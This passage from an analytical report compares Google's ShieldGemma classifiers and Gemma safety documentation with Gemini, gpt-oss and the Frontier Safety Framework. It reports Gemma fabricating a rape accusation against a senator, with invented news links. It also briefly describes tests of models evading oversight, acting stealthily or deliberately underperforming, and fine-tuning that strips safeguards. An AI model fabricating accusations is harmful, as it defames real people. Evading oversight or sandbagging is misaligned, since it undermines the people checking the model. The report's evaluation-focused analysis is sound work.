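| WildGuard 7B | 0.721 | Not given | 0.708 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | Not given | 0.683 | Not given |

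Averaged over the two datasets, the 9B model's AU-PRC was 10.8 points higher than that of LlamaGuard1, an earlier classifier from Meta. Its average F1 was 4.3 points higher than that of WildGuard, another open classifier. The 9B model beat LlamaGuard1 on both datasets, but it beat WildGuard only on OpenAI Moderation. On ToxicChat, WildGuard did better than the 2B and 9B ShieldGemma models. The team's statement that every ShieldGemma model outperforms every baseline is therefore true of the averages but not of each dataset.

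The F1 comparison also favours ShieldGemma, because the team reported its F1 at whichever threshold worked best on the test data. WildGuard gives only a yes or a no, so it has a single F1 score. A developer using ShieldGemma has to choose a threshold without knowing the right answers and may get a lower score.

For the OpenAI Moderation dataset, the team replaced its own policies with the dataset's definitions, and ShieldGemma still did well. This is some evidence that it can apply policies it was not trained on.

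On Google's own test set, the 9B ShieldGemma model led GPT-4 by less, with F1 scores of 0.828 against 0.810 for prompts and 0.753 against 0.713 for answers. These leads are modest given that ShieldGemma, unlike GPT-4, had trained on examples from the same source.

The smallest model may be enough for most developers. Its average AU-PRC on the outside datasets was only 1.2 points below the 9B model's, and it needs far less memory. Whether a developer should choose ShieldGemma at all in 2026 is less clear, because Google ran the tests itself and compared the models with classifiers from 2023 and 2024.

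### ShieldGemma 2 for images

Google released ShieldGemma 2 alongside Gemma 3 in March 2025. It is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B that takes an image and a written policy and produces the same kind of score. Developers can use it to screen images that people upload or an image generator produces. It covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence or gore.

For the training data in *ShieldGemma 2*, Zeng, Kurniawan, Mullins and colleagues (2025) made about 10,000 images per policy with Imagen, Google's image generator. They also chose 120,000 real images from a collection of about 10 billion, using a text classifier to find captions that suggested harm. For difficult cases, they generated images from prompts that the first ShieldGemma had misjudged. Adding these borderline images raised F1 from 91.3% to 93.7% for dangerous content and from 82.3% to 85.0% for violence,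 but made no difference for sexual content.

People labelled the training examples for the first ShieldGemma. For ShieldGemma 2, the team instead used Gemini 2 Flash, prompted with written policies and a few examples. This makes new policies cheaper to add, but ShieldGemma 2 may also learn Gemini's labelling mistakes.

The team tested the model on about 500 of its own synthetic images per policy. LlavaGuard, an image classifier from another research group, appears twice because the team tested it with two sets of instructions.

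| Classifier (F1, %) | Sexual | Dangerous | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| LlavaGuard 7B, Google's policies | 80.0 | 85.8 | 57.0 |
| LlavaGuard 7B, its original policies | 63.0 | 80.3 | 53.8 |

ShieldGemma 2 had the highest score in every category. The paper lists the model's average "PR-AUC" as 89.1%, but that number is the mean of the three F1 scores in the table.

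Some of the other scores are less impressive than they look. In the test for dangerous content, 67% of the images violated the policy, so a classifier that flagged every image would have 67% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 80%. LlavaGuard's results with its original policies match those figures. But Google's *ShieldGemma model card* lists an F1 of 55.7% for LlavaGuard in this category, and Google does not explain the discrepancy.

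The two LlavaGuard rows also show how much the wording of a policy matters. For sexual content, LlavaGuard scored 17 points higher with Google's policies than with its own, partly because its own rules cover more, including nudity. It could follow those rules correctly and still give answers that differ from Google's labels. According to the model card, ShieldGemma 2 is also "highly sensitive" to how a user describes the policy. Google promotes custom policies as an advantage of the model, but it trained ShieldGemma 2 on only three policies and gives no results for others. A developer who rewrites a policy would need to test the new version on labelled images.

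Developers also need to consider how rare harmful images are in their application, because a classifier's precision falls as they become rarer. In Google's test for sexual content, 39% of the images were explicit, and ShieldGemma 2 had 87.6% precision and 89.7% recall, which implies that it flagged about 8% of the harmless images. If people uploaded 10,000 images to a website and only 100 were explicit, a classifier with the same error rates would catch about 90 of them and wrongly block about 800 harmless images. It may wrongly block fewer in practice, since ordinary photographs are probably easier to judge than Google's test images, but precision in the test is still a poor guide to precision on a real website.

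The team also tested ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench, an outside dataset, after relabelling 603 of its images to fit Google's policies. The model's F1 for sexual content fell to 64.2%, still above GPT-4o mini's 57.1%. Too few dangerous or violent images remained after the relabelling for the team to report F1 in those categories.

### Coverage for Gemma 4

When ShieldGemma 2 came out, Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025) wrote in *Safer and Multimodal* that they hoped to offer it in smaller sizes and for more types of harm. In August 2026, Google's *ShieldGemma* page still listed only the original text models and one image model. Google has released no ShieldGemma built on Gemma 4.

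The older classifiers can still check Gemma 4's output, since they judge a text or image regardless of which model produced it. However, Gemma 4 accepts kinds of input that they do not cover. Three of its sizes take audio, and no ShieldGemma model does. ShieldGemma 2 judges one image at a time and cannot follow a conversation that mixes text and pictures. The team also says ShieldGemma 2 is not designed to catch an otherwise harmless picture made harmful by the words written on it. Google generated the first ShieldGemma's synthetic training examples in English only.

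Gemma 4's licence has no list of forbidden uses, but ShieldGemma 2 is still subject to Google's prohibited use policy, according to the model card. A developer who adds the classifier to Gemma 4 must therefore accept restrictions that do not apply to Gemma 4 itself.

### The withdrawal from AI Studio

In autumn 2025, a complaint by US Senator Marsha Blackburn tested the division of responsibility between Google and developers. Google was offering Gemma in AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma produced a false accusation. According to Digital Watch's *Google removes Gemma AI model following defamation claims*, the model made up an incident during a 1987 campaign and cited news links that did not exist.

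Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 31 October. Google announced hours later that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, as Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*. Google said it had not intended consumers to ask Gemma factual questions, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Developers could still use the model through Google's API.

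Senator Marsha Blackburn rejected this answer in a second letter, which her office excerpted in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She pointed out that the withdrawal did not affect the hundreds of applications that developers had already built with the same weights. Google cannot recall weights that have been downloaded.

Blackburn also argued that Google could have prevented the fabrication, because Gemini did not produce a false accusation when given the same question. One question is not enough to show that Gemini avoids such errors in general, but it suggests that Google's consumer product handled this case better than the model it offered to developers.

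Google's distinction between consumers and developers is reasonable for a downloaded model, because the developer controls the application. It is weaker for AI Studio, where Google ran both the model and the website and was therefore the one able to add safeguards.

ShieldGemma would probably not have solved the problem. None of its six harm types covers false statements as such, and a classifier that receives only the text cannot distinguish an invented accusation from an accurate news report. A developer could block all questions about crimes by named people, but that would also block discussion of real convictions.

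## How Gemma's documentation compares with Gemini's and with other open-weight releases

Developers who build on Gemma choose their own safeguards, so they need to know what the model can do without them. Google publishes a lot about how it built Gemma but little about severe risks, and does the reverse for Gemini. The table compares Google's documentation for Gemma 4 and recent Gemini models with OpenAI's for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025.

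| Point | Gemma 4 | Gemini | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad categories | Broad categories | Broad categories |
| Harmful output | Words only | Changes from the previous model | Scores |
| Dangerous capabilities | No results | Results in five areas | Results in three areas |
| Tests by outsiders | None reported | Google's summaries | Outside review of the method |
| Tests after hostile fine-tuning | None reported | Less relevant, as users lack the weights | Biology and hacking |

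### Architecture and training data

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the number of parameters in each part of each model, the memory the models need at different levels of compression, and the hardware used to train them, including the 10,240 Google-designed chips used for the 31B model. Google does not publish parameter counts for its large Gemini models. Publishing most of the Gemma details reveals little extra, because anyone who downloads the models can count their parameters and examine their structure.

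Outsiders cannot work out a list of training sources from the weights, so they depend on Google for it. The Gemma team describes the pre-training data in one sentence, as a large and diverse collection that includes web documents, code, images and audio, with a cutoff of January 2025. It does not give the number of tokens, although it did for the first three generations.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to complete a standard template about their training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, covers the whole Gemma 4 family. It adds some facts missing from the technical report. Google used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data, and the pre-training data also included video. Google gives people's chats with Gemini Apps as an example of the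 user data it uses to train AI models.

The summary is much less informative about sources. The template calls for a list of large public datasets and the most relevant website domains. Google gave general categories for both, such as educational, government, legal and research material, and named no dataset or website.

The summary's answer about publishers' rights is also hard to apply to Gemma, because it does not mention Gemma. It describes Google-Extended, a control that lets website owners decide whether Google may use their content to train the Gemini models behind certain products. A publisher cannot tell whether opting out kept a site's content out of Gemma 4. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found that the summary "differs only minimally" from the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family, so Google may have reused the text it wrote for Gemini.

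The lab scored Gemma 4's summary on 4 August 2026, marking each section on up to six measures. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score.

| Part of the summary | Transparency (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 88.89 | 65.79 |
| General information | 72.54 | 54.55 |
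| Public datasets | 6.92 | 0 |
| Scraped data | 59.53 | 39.76 |
| User data | 45.45 | 50.0 |
| Data processing | 90.0 | 67.86 |
| Overall | 59.54 | 53.6 |

Overall, Google received a C for both transparency and usefulness. It lost points mainly for giving general answers to questions that called for specific ones, and its completeness score for public datasets was only 5.26. Google scored 100 for consistency in every section, though answers can be consistent without being specific.

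The vagueness reflects company policy and is not specific to Gemma. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* is part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Google scored zero both for disclosing what it pays for licensed data and for naming its main sources of new human-written data. It told Stanford that it withholds those sources "for safety and security reasons". Those reasons could justify withholding some details, such as the sources of hazardous scientific text, but they are weak reasons for naming no source at all.

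### Severe risks in the Gemini reports

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Area | Google's main findings for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally too little new or complete detail to help attackers significantly |
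| Cybersecurity | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved in an older set, 0 of 13 in a newer one |
| Harmful manipulation | More effective than methods without generative AI, but no significant gain over earlier models |
| Machine-learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5, but well below the warning level |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved |

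Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level to show when a model might reach that level before the next assessment. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so Google kept additional safeguards in place as a precaution.

Google tests Gemini much more extensively than Gemma, for example on CBRN risks. Besides multiple-choice questions like those the Gemma team used, Google asked Gemini 3 Pro open-ended questions and had experts try to extract help that an attacker could not easily find on the web. It also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial in which outside researchers measured how much language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices.

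Google describes the information in multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A low score is therefore some reassurance about Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, since a model that lacks that information is unlikely to be much help. If a model scored high, finding out whether it could help someone cause harm would require the kinds of tests that Google ran on Gemini.

Independent groups also tested Gemini 3 Pro. They found that it could save time for technically trained users in chemistry and biology but offered little to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them. They rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels. The results are limited as independent evidence because Google chose the testers and summarised their findings. The testers also used an earlier version of the model, though Google judged that the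 final version was not materially more capable. The Gemma 4 report does not mention any outside safety testing.

Publishing results also lets readers see when a developer changes its standards and what effect the change has. At first, Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN, but it later concluded that the model had not. Google then revised the Framework to focus more on expected real-world harm. Under the revised version, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even meet the alert threshold.

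The misalignment tests measure whether a model could understand its situation and evade oversight, but not whether it tends to do so, a limitation noted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The same comparison praises the tests' "high level of detail" and notes that they are open source. Outsiders could therefore run them on Gemma 4 without waiting for Google.

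Google has since expanded its reporting. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers CBRN, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control, with a section on independent testing for each of the three kinds of misuse. Google also examined whether the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly on them. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI now automates parts of the work. Eight pages cover the safeguards against misuse, including how well they withstand attempts to get around them, while the entire safety section of the Gemma 4 report is about 600 words long.

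Some of this difference is reasonable, because Argon was Google's most powerful model. Google at first withheld it from the public over safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, Google released another model in the series to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). A company can offer a hosted model to a small group of users first and widen access as it learns more, but it can't do this once it has published a model's weights.

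### What the Framework allows for open weights

Google published version 3.1 of the Framework on 17 April 2026, about two weeks after it released the first Gemma 4 models. Under this version, Google assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it outside the company. Google DeepMind describes frontier models as its most powerful foundation models. In July 2026, its Framework page listed a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro but none for any Gemma model.

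For models that are not at the frontier, Google "may" check whether a full assessment is necessary, and this check can use a model's size, origins and general benchmark scores. The Gemma team could therefore uphold the Framework, as it says it does, without testing Gemma 4 itself for any dangerous capability.

A future Gemma model might reach a critical level for misuse. Google would then have to meet two conditions before releasing it:

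- **Safeguards in use.** Measures such as monitoring must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google has to support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and an internal governance body has to accept it.
- **Security of the weights.** Google must protect the weights against theft and unauthorised changes. It can set aside its recommended level of security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

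The Framework therefore does not rule out publishing the weights of a model that has reached a critical level. It also does not explain how Google would balance the benefits of an open release against the risks.

The condition on safeguards would still apply to an open-weight model, but the model could hardly meet it in the usual way. Google's examples are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, detecting and fixing jailbreaks, verifying users, and paying people to report faults. Only safety training stays with a downloaded model, and Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove it.

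Google could still argue that the release adds little risk. When it judges the remaining risk, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker protections. This is close to the argument the Gemma team made for its first release, and it has the same weakness. But under the Framework, Google would be applying it to models that could contribute to severe harm.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

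Google's reporting on Gemini has also had gaps. In spring 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limits and to be open about its risk assessments. A Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but Google had still not published a card a week later.

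The card that eventually appeared was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager", according to Fortune. Google called the accusation that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a more complete safety report "once per model family".

Testing before release protects users even if the results are not public. But users and outside experts cannot check the tests until the developer publishes them, and by then many people may already depend on the model. Bankston also worried that reporting once per family could leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original. This is a larger problem for Gemma because anyone can make such a version without telling Google.

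Google responded to at least part of the criticism. It published the Gemini 3 Pro Framework report in the same month it released the model, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it contains more essential information than earlier cards. The Gemma reports, by contrast, became less informative over time.

### Other open-weight releases

OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss are the most useful comparison because they address what an attacker could do with the weights. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, training it to use web browsing on biological tasks and to solve capture-the-flag challenges. Outside experts reviewed the method.

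OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy requires strong safeguards. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below that level. The fine-tuned model did not substantially advance the biological capabilities already available to the public through other open models, though it might slightly increase them.

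This is better evidence about an open-weight release than a test of the unaltered model, which leaves out the most obvious step an attacker would take. It estimates what a skilled team could achieve at the time of release, though attackers may later achieve more by finding better training methods or combining the model with better tools. Google has not published such an estimate for any generation of Gemma.

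OpenAI also published gpt-oss's scores, alongside those of one of its closed models, on tests for several kinds of harmful content and for resistance to jailbreaks. Google's recent model cards for Gemini instead give the change in each safety score since an earlier model. These changes show whether Gemini has improved but not how often it gives a harmful answer, and Google published even less than this for Gemma 4.

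Chinese developers vary in how much safety testing they report. DeepSeek's first paper on its R1 model, in January 2025, contained no safety test results. The version that *Nature* published that September added results on public safety benchmarks and warned that fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 listed how often the model withstood several kinds of automated attack, alongside results for DeepSeek and Qwen models. These tests cover harmful output rather than dangerous capabilities, but they provide figures that the Gemma 4 report lacks.

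Meta has also published brief documentation. According to Fortune, its model card for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, was similar in length and detail to Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety experts criticised both cards.

### How much testing does an open model need?

Testing Gemma less than Gemini can be defended as proportionate, because smaller models can usually do less, while expert interviews and laboratory trials cost about as much for a small model as for a large one. If Google had to repeat the full Gemini testing programme for all five sizes of Gemma 4, it might release fewer models or release them later, and developers and safety researchers would then lose some of the benefits of open weights. Google makes proportionality central to the Framework, in which it aims to balance safety with innovation.

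Size is an unreliable guide to capability, however. The smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with about a tenth of the parameters, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. A rule that exempted small models would have exempted this one despite its similar performance to the larger model.

Open models arguably need more testing than hosted ones because Google cannot correct them after release. For a hosted model, the gap between the Framework's alert threshold and the critical level only has to cover improvements made before the next assessment, when Google can add safeguards or restrict access. People can use a downloaded model indefinitely and keep improving it with fine-tuning and new tools, so the gap has to cover those later improvements too.

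Google also gets less information about how people use Gemma after its release. Under the Framework, Google can revise its assessment of a hosted model as it observes the model's use. The Gemma team says it is committed to "monitoring downstream model usage", but does not explain how it would do so on private computers.

The disagreement matters most for models that might be close to a critical level. If Gemma 4 is far below every critical level even after hostile fine-tuning, a short assessment would be enough, and Google could publish it without giving attackers much help. If it is close to one, it needs more testing than a hosted model of the same ability, because its release can't be undone. Google could find out which case applies at moderate cost by fine-tuning and testing only the largest Gemma 4 model. The result could reasonably cover the smaller sizes, as long as they are weaker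 at the same dangerous tasks.
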